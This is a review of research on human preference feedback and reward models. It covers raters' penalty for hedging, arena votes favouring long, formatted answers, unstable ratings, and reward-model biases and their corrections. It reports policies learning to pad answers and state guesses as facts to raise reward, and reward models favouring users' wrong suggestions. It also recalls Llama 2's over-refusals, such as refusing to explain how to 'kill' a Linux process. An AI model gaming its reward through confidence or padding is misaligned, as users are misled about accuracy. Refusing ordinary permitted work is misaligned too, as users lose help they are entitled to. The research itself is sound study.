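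The assertive instruction raised quality scores only slightly compared with no instruction, while the cautious instruction produced the lowest scores. Raters may therefore penalize answers for sounding unsure more than they reward them for sounding certain.

Hosking and colleagues found that, at a given level of quality, raters judged Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, to be more assertive than the other models. They call this preliminary evidence about the effect of training, because the models differ in many other ways.

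### A penalty for hedging

An answer can seem confident because it stresses its certainty or because it expresses no doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) separated the two by counting strengtheners, such as "I'm 100% certain it's", and weakeners, such as "Perhaps it's", in four collections of preference pairs, one of them synthetic.

Raters preferred plain texts, which had no markers of certainty or doubt, to both emphatic and hedged ones. Strengtheners appeared in 2.72% of the chosen texts and 2.95% of the rejected ones, and plain texts won 9% more often than emphatic ones. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. These differences are small, and the two texts in a pair differ in more than their hedges, so some hedged answers may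 have lost because they were vague or wrong.

Zhou and colleagues found a much larger gap in a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these collections. They gave it questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" with only the opening of an answer, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged openings implies that a rater would pick the plain one 99.7% of the time. The preference in the training data is far weaker. The reward model may have exaggerated a slight preference, or its scores may reflect the oddity of the test, in which no answer named a city. The order of the three scores is therefore better evidence than their size.

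Another experiment, by Zhou and colleagues, suggests that plain statements do so well because readers take an answer without hedges as confident, even if it has no emphasis. The researchers showed 25 people trivia questions about little-known capitals, again with only the opening of an AI system's answer, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and just as often when it was plain. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

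Raters can also have good reason to mark down hedged answers. Zhou and colleagues gave nine models multiple-choice questions and, in most prompts, asked them to express how certain they were. Answers that expressed certainty were right 53% of the time, and those that expressed uncertainty were right 32% of the time. A rater who cannot check the facts will therefore be right more often by picking the emphatic answer over the hedged one than by picking at random. This preference becomes harmful when the policy learns to leave out hedges without becoming more accurate.

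Readers who get feedback learn to distrust misplaced confidence. In a game of 50 rounds, players decided whether to trust each answer and then learned whether they had decided well. One group saw five early answers that were emphatic but wrong. These players made the right decision in 76% of the early rounds and in only 86% of the later ones, even though the stated confidence was accurate again. Another group saw five early answers that were right but hedged, and made the right decision in 66% of the early rounds and 98% of the later ones. Only the false certainty did lasting damage. A rater who judges a pair of answers and moves on seldom learns which was true, and so has little chance to develop the same distrust.

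Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training, again using prompts that mostly asked for an expression of certainty. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 used more weakeners than strengtheners, and the RLHF versions did the reverse. The reward scores are consistent with this, since emphatic statements score below plain ones but well above hedged ones. For Llama 2, the comparison cannot separate the effect of RLHF from that of the earlier fine-tuning on demonstrations.

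Newer studies test whether people act on hedges, not whether they prefer answers without them. Zhou and colleagues studied only English and recruited only in the United States. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) extends their finding about reliance to other languages. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted what a model told them during a shared task. When the researchers added hedges to exactly the turns where the model was wrong, people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly.

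The hedges worked less well when the model's own uncertainty determined where they went. About three in ten hedges then fell on correct turns, and acceptance of those turns dropped from 87% to 49%, although the overall differences in this condition were not statistically significant. So people do use hedges as information, and a poorly placed hedge makes a correct answer less convincing. Neither study repeats the comparison between crowdworkers' and researchers' error checks, so the evidence for it still comes from 2023 models.

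### Preferences constructed on the spot

Training on a rater's choice assumes that the choice reveals a preference the rater already had. This can be tested by asking for the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Ignoring ties, raters would repeat their choices at this rate if they had an 80% chance of picking one of the two answers in each pair and chose independently each time. Choices marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on those marked "much better".

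*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) connects such instability to sixty years of research on surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave nearly random answers. Researchers call these answers non-attitudes. People who hold no opinion give them to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. Later work by the psychologist Paul Slovic and others showed that people often construct a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations are most noticeable at that moment.

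Ghafouri and colleagues examined two public datasets. One of them, PRISM, contains people's scores for chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items scored by the same person, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart. One person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a correct explanation of the rules of geocaching 89 one time and 15 another.

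The researchers then classified 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences. In one constructed preference, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model received scores of 87 and 54. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the rater had in mind. These proportions do not show how often raters lack a preference, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for their large differences in score. They also based the classification on their own reading of the content, not on reasons the raters gave.

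In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to an equivalent request in different words. Across three pairs of equivalent prompts, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points.

The paper's most striking figure comes from this dataset: removing the inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. To identify those raters, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and computed for each rater and theme:

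inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

A value near 1 means that knowing the theme does not help predict this person's scores. Raters below the median gave harm scores about 13 points higher, on average, than raters above it. Ghafouri and colleagues then simulated panels of five raters, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. They compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn only from the more consistent half.

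There are two reasons to treat the 18.6% with care. First, an appendix reports reversals on 17 prompts with only the more consistent raters and on 11 with only the less consistent ones, and these counts do not obviously match the percentage. Second, the counts show that verdicts also change when the panels come from the less consistent half, and some verdicts would change between any two panels of five.

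The other reason is that the formula rates someone who scores every prompt about self-harm at 100 as highly consistent, and someone who distinguishes mild self-harm prompts from severe ones as less consistent, because their scores vary more. The analysis may therefore remove some of the most discerning raters, which could also help explain why the remaining ones give higher harm scores.

The repeated scores in PRISM do not have this problem, and inattention alone does not seem to explain the instability. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persists among people who pass attention checks. They also report that demographic and psychological traits predict almost none of it, so developers could not remove it by screening raters for those traits. But both datasets use 100-point scales, on which people probably drift more than when they choose between two answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept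 that raters' preferences are likely to be stable when one answer is clearly better.

When two answers seem about equally good, a rater with no settled view may choose by whatever stands out, such as a hedge. Across thousands of such pairs, random variation largely cancels out, but a slight preference that most raters share remains, so a reward model can learn it even when most of the individual choices behind it are unstable. The preference against hedges in the data could be of this kind, but neither repeat-rating study examined whether the choices that changed had depended on tone.

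## Do raters prefer long, formatted and inoffensive answers?

Raters can judge length, formatting and inoffensiveness without checking any facts, just as they can judge a confident tone. They may choose long, formatted or inoffensive answers because they want them, or because they take these features as signs of a good answer. In the second case, a model can learn to produce the features without the quality. Who is choosing also matters, because paid raters follow a developer's instructions, while volunteers and ordinary users can vote for whatever they like.

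### Estimating the effect of style from votes

Much of the evidence on length and formatting comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. The site ranks the models by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with one score per model instead of one per answer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains how the group behind the site added style to the formula:

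P(A wins) = σ( s_A − s_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) turns any number into a probability. The z terms measure how the two answers differ in length and in their numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. Each term starts as the difference between the two answers' counts, divided by the sum of those counts. A gap of 20 tokens therefore gives 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520. LMSYS then normalises the four terms so that their weights, the γs, are comparable.

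The regression estimates the scores and the weights together. If people vote for long answers whichever model wrote them, the weight on length accounts for that preference, so the preference doesn't raise the scores of wordy models.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
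| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length has by far the largest weight in the regression. If two models were equally strong, an answer one unit longer on the normalised scale would win 56% of the time, while an answer with one unit more of lists would win just under 51% of the time. Adding length to the regression cuts the weight on lists by more than two-thirds. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so raters' apparent preference for lists was largely due to length.

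Controlling for all four features changed some models' ranks substantially. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. A version of GPT-4o stayed first. When LMSYS controlled for length alone, GPT-4o-mini fell only to 8th, so its formatting had probably won it votes as well.

These are correlations. A worked solution is longer than a bare answer and more likely to be right, so some of the effect that the regression attributes to length may be due to quality. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and hoped to run randomised trials.

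### Other groups of users

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes similar tendencies among registered users of the company's chat application. The application occasionally shows users a second model's answer beside the current model's so they can choose the better one. Most of these users are casual judges, with about 60% comparing three pairs or fewer. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Users also preferred richer formatting.

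Again, the rankings depended on style. When Scale AI controlled for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 1st to 4th and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th. Controlling for formatting alone raised OpenAI's o3, which often returned plain text, from 9th to 5th.

The French government runs an arena for a different group of users. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the arena had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026 and that 89% of the prompts were in French. Visitors need no account and receive no pay or badges, and many use the site at school or university. After they vote, the site names the models and estimates how much energy each answer used.

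The service also ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula. compar:IA's *From votes to a leaderboard* cautions that the ranking reflects users' preferences, not the accuracy of the answers. aivancity's *Popularité, biais et souveraineté* reports that one version put the French company Mistral's Medium 3.1 first, ahead of models from Google and Alibaba. Better French, a more appealing style or the large share of educational prompts could each explain that result. A Bradley–Terry score alone doesn't separate these causes, so the ranking isn't evidence that French voters prefer long answers. But the government publishes the conversations and votes, so researchers could test for that preference by adding LMSYS's style terms to the formula.

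### Length as a sign of quality

One of Scale AI's results suggests that users rely on signs of quality. Answers that took longer to load won more often, though presumably few users like waiting. Scale AI attributes this to users subconsciously associating the wait with a more thorough answer, but slow models may also differ in ways the regression doesn't account for.

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowdworkers and experts to judge deliberately flawed answers. The annotators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. Hosking and colleagues found that raters often miss factual errors. But a very short answer may also leave out something the reader needs, so part of the penalty for short answers is probably deserved.

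Lambert suggests that people who judge quickly may find longer answers more thorough, helpful or trustworthy. But Llama 3's assistants did extremely well in Arena votes, which he attributes to their answers being shorter and wittier than those of other models at the time.

People probably prefer longer answers partly because the answers contain more information and partly because length looks like a sign of effort. These studies cannot show how much each reason contributes, because none varied length while holding the information constant.

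### Headings, lists and bold text

The arena regressions test only the features their designers thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) find features without choosing them in advance. For each pair of answers, they subtract one embedding from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes complicated data with a few active features, on the results. It learns 32 recurring kinds of difference, about four of which apply to a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and a regression estimates how much the feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held equal.

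Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. A direct, relevant answer and structured formatting consistently predicted raters' choices. On Arena, answers with headings, lists and bold text had a win rate 19 percentage points higher. In Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by recruited annotators, using paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered the win rate by 48 points.

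These effects look much larger than LMSYS's, but the two methods measure different things. LMSYS splits formatting into three overlapping counts and controls for the strength of the model that wrote each answer. Movva and colleagues control only for length, so if stronger models also use more formatting, the estimated effect of formatting includes some of the effect of model strength.

A large effect doesn't always mean that raters like or dislike the feature itself. Community Alignment's annotators marked down answers that emphasised sustainability by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions asked.

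Formatting is more likely to be a matter of taste, because annotators differed over it more than over any other feature. An estimated 18% preferred paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority. Movva and colleagues could predict a person's choices slightly better after estimating that person's preference from up to 16 other conversations. This consistency suggests that many people have a real preference about layout, even if some also read a tidy list as a sign of care. A single model trained on everyone's choices will still follow the majority.

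### The Llama 4 variant

Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (April 2025) reported that "an experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on the arena, near the top of the ranking. That version was tuned to please voters, and Meta offered a different one for download.

The arena's operators published more than 2,000 of the variant's contests. In these, the variant wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The operators said that Meta should have made clear that the variant was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and the variant's name on the site included the word "Experimental". The operators then tightened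 the rules.

When the arena added the released version of Maverick, it came 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Five months later, it tied for last among 13 models in Scale AI's ranking.

When the arena's operators later added emojis and tone to their regression, the experimental variant dropped in the ranking. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that Grok-3 also fell, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. Style therefore seems to explain part of the variant's success, but how much is unknown because the two versions of Maverick may have differed in more than style.

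### Words that models overuse

Answers in an arena contest usually differ in both content and style. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to hold content constant and vary only word choice.

Juzek and Ward first had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. The tuned model used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the base model, and the verb "underscore" almost 30 times as often. They then had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of 50 other abstracts from keywords. They discarded versions with notorious words such as "delve", which readers may have learned to dislike. For 30 of the abstracts, they paired the versions with the most and fewest overused words. The two versions were almost equal in length.

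AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, most of them in Africa. They excluded nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks. Across the remaining 4,039 comparisons, raters chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats all the choices as independent, although each person made up to 20 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but they tested whether its average differed from zero instead of from 50%. The figures they report imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 49% to 55%, which includes 50%, the value for no preference.

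If the preference is real, certain words may be another sign that raters use to judge quality when they skim unfamiliar text. Juzek and Ward suggest this explanation, but the participants' age or dialect could also be the reason. In pairs where the richer version contained "nuanced", it won only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Perhaps participants had come to recognise "nuanced" as a mark of machine writing and no longer took it as a sign of quality. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, and say testing it needs more data.

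### Refusals and offensive answers

An answer can be inoffensive because it avoids harmful content, keeps a neutral tone or declines the request altogether. People rate these very differently.

Developers ask paid raters to mark down harmful content. For InstructGPT, presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI told contractors to watch for abusive or offensive language, sexual or violent content the user hadn't requested, and encouragement of illegal acts. OpenAI ranked helpfulness above both truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but below both for the final evaluations.

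When Anthropic collected harmlessness data in 2022, it asked workers to provoke the model and pick the more harmful of two replies instead of the better one. Anthropic recorded the other reply as preferred. The recorded preferences are therefore judgements about harm and may not match what the workers would have liked to read.

Anthropic published these choices together with its helpfulness data as HH-RLHF, one of the datasets that Movva and colleagues analysed. Replies that went along with violent or illegal requests had a win rate 14 points lower, as did replies that expressed uncertainty or deflected the question instead of answering directly. A model trained on both kinds of data has to learn which requests to refuse, and raters penalise mistakes in either direction.

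Arena's voters receive no instructions about harm, and they strongly dislike refusals. A refusal lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, the largest effect that Movva and colleagues found on Arena. In the clearest examples, one model rightly refused a toxic request, the other often produced unsafe content, and voters overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Avoiding sexual content lowered the win rate by another 14 points. These preferences are unsurprising because voters are judging answers to their own requests.

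Arena's voters don't reward a neutral tone either. The site's operators had a language model classify each answer's tone and found that neutral answers lost to every other tone except "negative". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and even very negative answers did so 54% of the time, probably because some visitors ask a model to insult them for fun.

PRISM paid its participants and encouraged them to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. Participants liked neutral answers but not evasive ones. A neutral, formal tone raised the win rate by 9 points, and asserting a definite opinion lowered it by 8. Declining to express any opinion lowered it by 14, while giving substantive information about abortion instead of avoiding the question raised it by 11.

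Raters in different datasets also disagree about humour, informality and criticism. Flippant jokes help an answer on Arena and Reddit but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters like an informal tone, which PRISM's participants disliked most. Reddit users reward a critical stance, while Community Alignment's annotators penalise it. These differences are mostly between unpaid users, on Arena and Reddit, and recruited annotators, in the other three datasets. But the two groups also saw different prompts and kinds of answers, so pay and instructions may not be the cause.

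A dataset can only reveal preferences about features that differ between the paired answers. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed annotators to hold conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differed in tone and willingness to engage. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to express diverse values and differed mainly in content, so its annotators had fewer chances to show what they thought of refusals.

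Raters dislike refusals, and developers have rules against harm. The two conflict most when a request is harmful, because a helpful answer breaks the rules. When a subject is only controversial, a model can satisfy both the raters and the rules by giving real information in a neutral tone. Training on raters' choices may therefore encourage the balanced overviews that chatbots often give when asked contested questions, although Movva and colleagues did not test this.

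Some developers made their models too cautious. Lambert recalls that in 2023 Llama 2's chat model refused to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process and warned against harming "any other living being". He blames the balance developers set in their data guidelines and the way they deployed the models more than RLHF itself. Developers have since narrowed the range of requests that models refuse. Meta reported in 2025 that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for Llama 3.3.

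Developers can also reverse votes after collecting them. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena votes, and it picked the right answer in only 8.9% of safety tests, where guessing would score 25%. When they reversed 1,000 votes in which people had most clearly chosen an unsafe answer over a refusal, the score rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the other tests.

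## What does the reward model learn, and do AI judges share its biases?

A reward model has to infer what raters value from the answers they chose. When good answers also tend to be long, neatly formatted or confident, the model can predict many of the choices from those features alone. It may then give the features more weight than the raters did, or reward them where the raters would not.

### Quality and its companions

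Suppose raters always choose the better of two answers, and the better answer is also the longer one in 70 of 100 pairs. A model that ignores quality and always picks the longer answer would agree with the raters in those 70 pairs. Only the other 30 pairs can distinguish a preference for quality from a preference for length.

A reward model that could partly recognise quality would still rely on length. Suppose it can identify the better answer 60% of the time, from cues unrelated to length. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting model adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points to the longer answer's score and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 points to the score of the answer that looks better. If the shorter answer looks better, the longer one still scores 0.44 points higher, so the model gives it a 61% chance of being preferred. For pairs like these, that prediction is correct. But a policy trained on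 the scores can make its answers longer without making them better, and the reward model will still score them higher.

More pairs of the same kind would not change these weights, but a more reliable way of recognising quality would. Real raters are also inconsistent, so a win for a shorter answer may be an accident rather than evidence against length.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature spurious if it makes no difference to an answer's true quality when the prompt and all other features are fixed. This definition suggests a test in which one feature is changed, and the rest of the answer is kept the same, to see whether the score changes.

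### Length and formatting in early reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to questions. Stack takes its preferences from upvotes on a technical question-and-answer site. RLCD is synthetic, and a model instructed to be unhelpful wrote one answer in each pair. The researchers also trained a second set of reward models after discarding pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones.

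| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation of score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy after balancing lengths | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation after balancing lengths | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

The correlations are calculated across eight answers to the same prompt. On WebGPT, people chose the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, yet the reward model's scores correlated strongly with length. Always picking the longer answer would have been only about six points less accurate than using the reward model.

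To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked how far each chosen answer scored above the rejected one during training. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. When the two scores were far apart, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when raters had rejected it. Balancing the lengths removed the correlation between length and score on WebGPT but left the model barely more accurate than guessing, which suggests it had learned little else. On RLCD, most of the correlation remained after balancing.

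The policies then learned to write longer answers. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230 after training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Singhal and colleagues compared rewards before and after training among answers of similar length, and found that factors other than length accounted for only 2% of the improvement on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

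They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. The judges may have favored longer answers too, so people might not have found the two policies equally good. But length alone doesn't explain the 56% win rate. The length-only policy averaged 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time, so training on length had evidently changed something else about the answers.

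A reward model can learn to prefer formatting from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) removed every answer with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They tested it on pairs of answers that were identical except for the formatting, and it scored the version with a list higher 51% of the time. They then added training pairs that differed only in the list, with the list version always labeled as preferred. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, the model scored the list version higher 71.5% of the time, and at 0.7% it did so 77.5% of the time. For bold text, making 0.7% of the data equivalent pairs raised the figure from 57.5% to 88%.

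Ordinary preference data is less one-sided, since the winning answer usually differs from the losing one in many ways and some formatted answers lose. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a formatting bias from little evidence when nothing in the data contradicts that bias. Policies trained on these reward models used more bold text and lists, and the increase was larger when the policy kept generating new answers for scoring than when it trained once on a fixed set.

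### Where reward models and people disagree

A reward model that favours lists may just be reproducing what raters want. To find out, researchers have to show people and reward models the same pairs of answers, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* did for five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The study compared these two versions, so any side effects of the rewriting should appear in both. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same pairs.

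People and reward models both usually preferred the more structured version. The models chose it 89.5% of the time, people did so about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 13% of pairs. The reward models seem to have learned what people actually like about this part of the assistant register.

The models matched people's preferences much less closely on length, choosing the longer version 60.1% of the time when people chose it only 33.7% of the time. GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, so this is close to the missing test of length with the information held constant. People mostly rejected the padding, which suggests that Arena's voters like long answers largely for their content, though clumsy rewriting could also have put people off.

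The models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. The two disagreed on more than half of the pairs. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would have disagreed on 49%, so the models' choices were practically useless for predicting which jargon people would accept. They also disagreed on more than half of the vagueness pairs, where the models chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time. That comparison is weaker because the researchers judged those pairs themselves, reasoning that the questions required expert knowledge. But the reward models chose flattery somewhat less often than people did.

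The study looked for the source of these biases in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, on which all four reward models had been trained. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. Yet people clearly disliked jargon when it was the main difference between two answers. One explanation is that jargon accompanied knowledgeable answers in the training data, and the reward models learned to reward it for its own sake. The paper treats the Skywork labels as human choices, but the collection merges several datasets, and some of the labels may have come from models.

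Across the five features, adding more of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices on the rewritten pairs and at 0.36 with the reward models' choices. The second link in the proposed chain therefore holds, but reward models do not simply copy raters' preferences. They largely reproduce raters' preference for structure, but their bias toward padding, jargon and vagueness comes at least partly from the models themselves.

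### Stated confidence

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor stated confidence when the answer itself stays the same. They took chosen and rejected answers from RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and added a line stating a confidence from 0 to 10. Each answer appeared once with a random high number (7 to 10) and once with a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a better score, even when the benchmark marked the answer as worse.

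Few raters can have taught the reward models this directly. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets rarely ask for a numerical confidence, so raters hardly ever had to choose between a confidence score of 9 and one of 2. The reward models presumably generalized from ordinary wording, for example by extending the penalty for hedging that Zhou and colleagues found.

Leng and colleagues also compared models just before and after preference tuning. On a set of common-sense questions, the SFT models stated a wide range of confidence levels, while the tuned versions mostly gave numbers near the top of the scale. This happened with both PPO and DPO. Because each comparison starts from the SFT model, the demonstrations can't explain the change, though they might explain the difference in Zhou and colleagues' comparison of Llama 2 models.

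The bias against hedging persists in stronger reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. A policy trained on such scores would get a higher reward for stating a guess as a fact.

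Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. One gives the reward model extra training on their modified answers. A chosen answer should now score higher with high confidence than with low confidence, and a rejected answer should do the opposite. The other correction leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward whenever the policy states its confidence:

r = r̂ + 2 · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence rescaled from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, full confidence adds a point to the reward and zero confidence subtracts one. If it scores one point below average, the effects reverse. A policy therefore gets the highest reward by being confident only about answers that score above average.

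Both corrections reduced calibration error, the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. On school math problems, the retrained reward model cut a Llama 3 policy's calibration error by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points. Scores on two tests of general conversation stayed close to those from ordinary PPO.

But neither method checks whether an answer is true. The retrained reward model learns from which answer raters preferred, and the adjusted reward depends on the reward model's score. If raters missed a false claim in a persuasive answer, as Hosking and colleagues found they often do, both methods would still encourage the policy to state it confidently.

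### Corrections and their side effects

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tried to remove a reward model's bias toward bold text and lists by deleting every training pair that contained either. This eliminated the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and made the model less accurate on RewardBench.

They had more success with a reward model that produces two scores. Training fits the sum of the scores to the raters' choices. It also pushes the first score to be unrelated to the amount of formatting and the second to follow it closely. Developers can use only the first score as the reward. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, with little change in accuracy.

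*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* adds training data instead. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing answer, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. Training on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature reduced average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, without a noticeable loss on RewardBench.

Most of that gain came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by about 17. The 3-point fall for length could easily be due to chance, and the rises of about 4 points each for structure and flattery could also be. The method will probably overcorrect because the added feature always appears in the losing answer, which trains the models to mark down structure even though people like it.

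Fein and colleagues edit the reward model's internal activations. They average the activations over hedged answers, subtract the average over the same answers without hedges, and treat the difference as the direction that represents hedging. They then remove the part of the activations along that direction before the model computes a score. The edited models penalised hedges less. They still scored a plain statement higher when they could identify the right answer, and scored a hedged one higher when they could not. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

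Agreement with the user was harder to remove. Even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly, the reward models favoured the user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing the corresponding direction also made them less likely to agree with users who were right.

Developers may have overcorrected for length bias. Fein and colleagues compared wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones in a short and a long version. An older reward model gave the long version higher scores, but several newer ones penalised it, so a short wrong answer more often beat a long correct one. Benchmarks might not expose this overcorrection. *UNMASK* (2026) analysed RewardBench 2 and found that length and formatting helped identify the rejected answers in one of its six parts, so a reward model could do well on that part by penalising long, formatted answers.

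Correcting for one bias can also make another worse. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against one of the newer reward models, with a penalty for every token. The answers became shorter but more confident, and the model got fewer open-ended trivia questions right, though its score on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy changed, so the penalty caused both effects. Apparently, because the policy could no longer raise its score with longer answers, training favored more confident ones instead.

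Testing the corrected reward model on existing answers would not have revealed this shift, because it appeared only in answers the policy wrote after training on the new reward. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections and concluded that none had reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift. The correction in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* could also cause one, since the study tested reward models but did not train a policy on them.

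### Who supplies the preferences

Open projects usually disclose who judged their data, as Olmo 3 does for its GPT-judged pairs. GPT-4 judged every pair in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset of about 60,000 pairs. A larger collection of 700,000 pairs from the RLHFlow project combines UltraFeedback with human choices and Reddit votes, and developers have used it to train several strong open reward models. A model trained on such a mixture learns from both people and GPT-4.

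Public evidence shows that AI judges supply a large part of the preferences for open models, but it isn't enough to estimate the proportion for the most widely used assistants. OpenAI and Anthropic described their human raters in papers from 2022, but those papers don't show how much of the feedback behind current assistants comes from people.

The available comparisons suggest that AI judges often have stronger stylistic preferences than people, so substituting them for human raters may affect register. When Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed a single feature from otherwise identical answers, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 86.75% and the one with a list 75.75%. In the same researchers' analysis, Arena's voters showed no preference for emojis.

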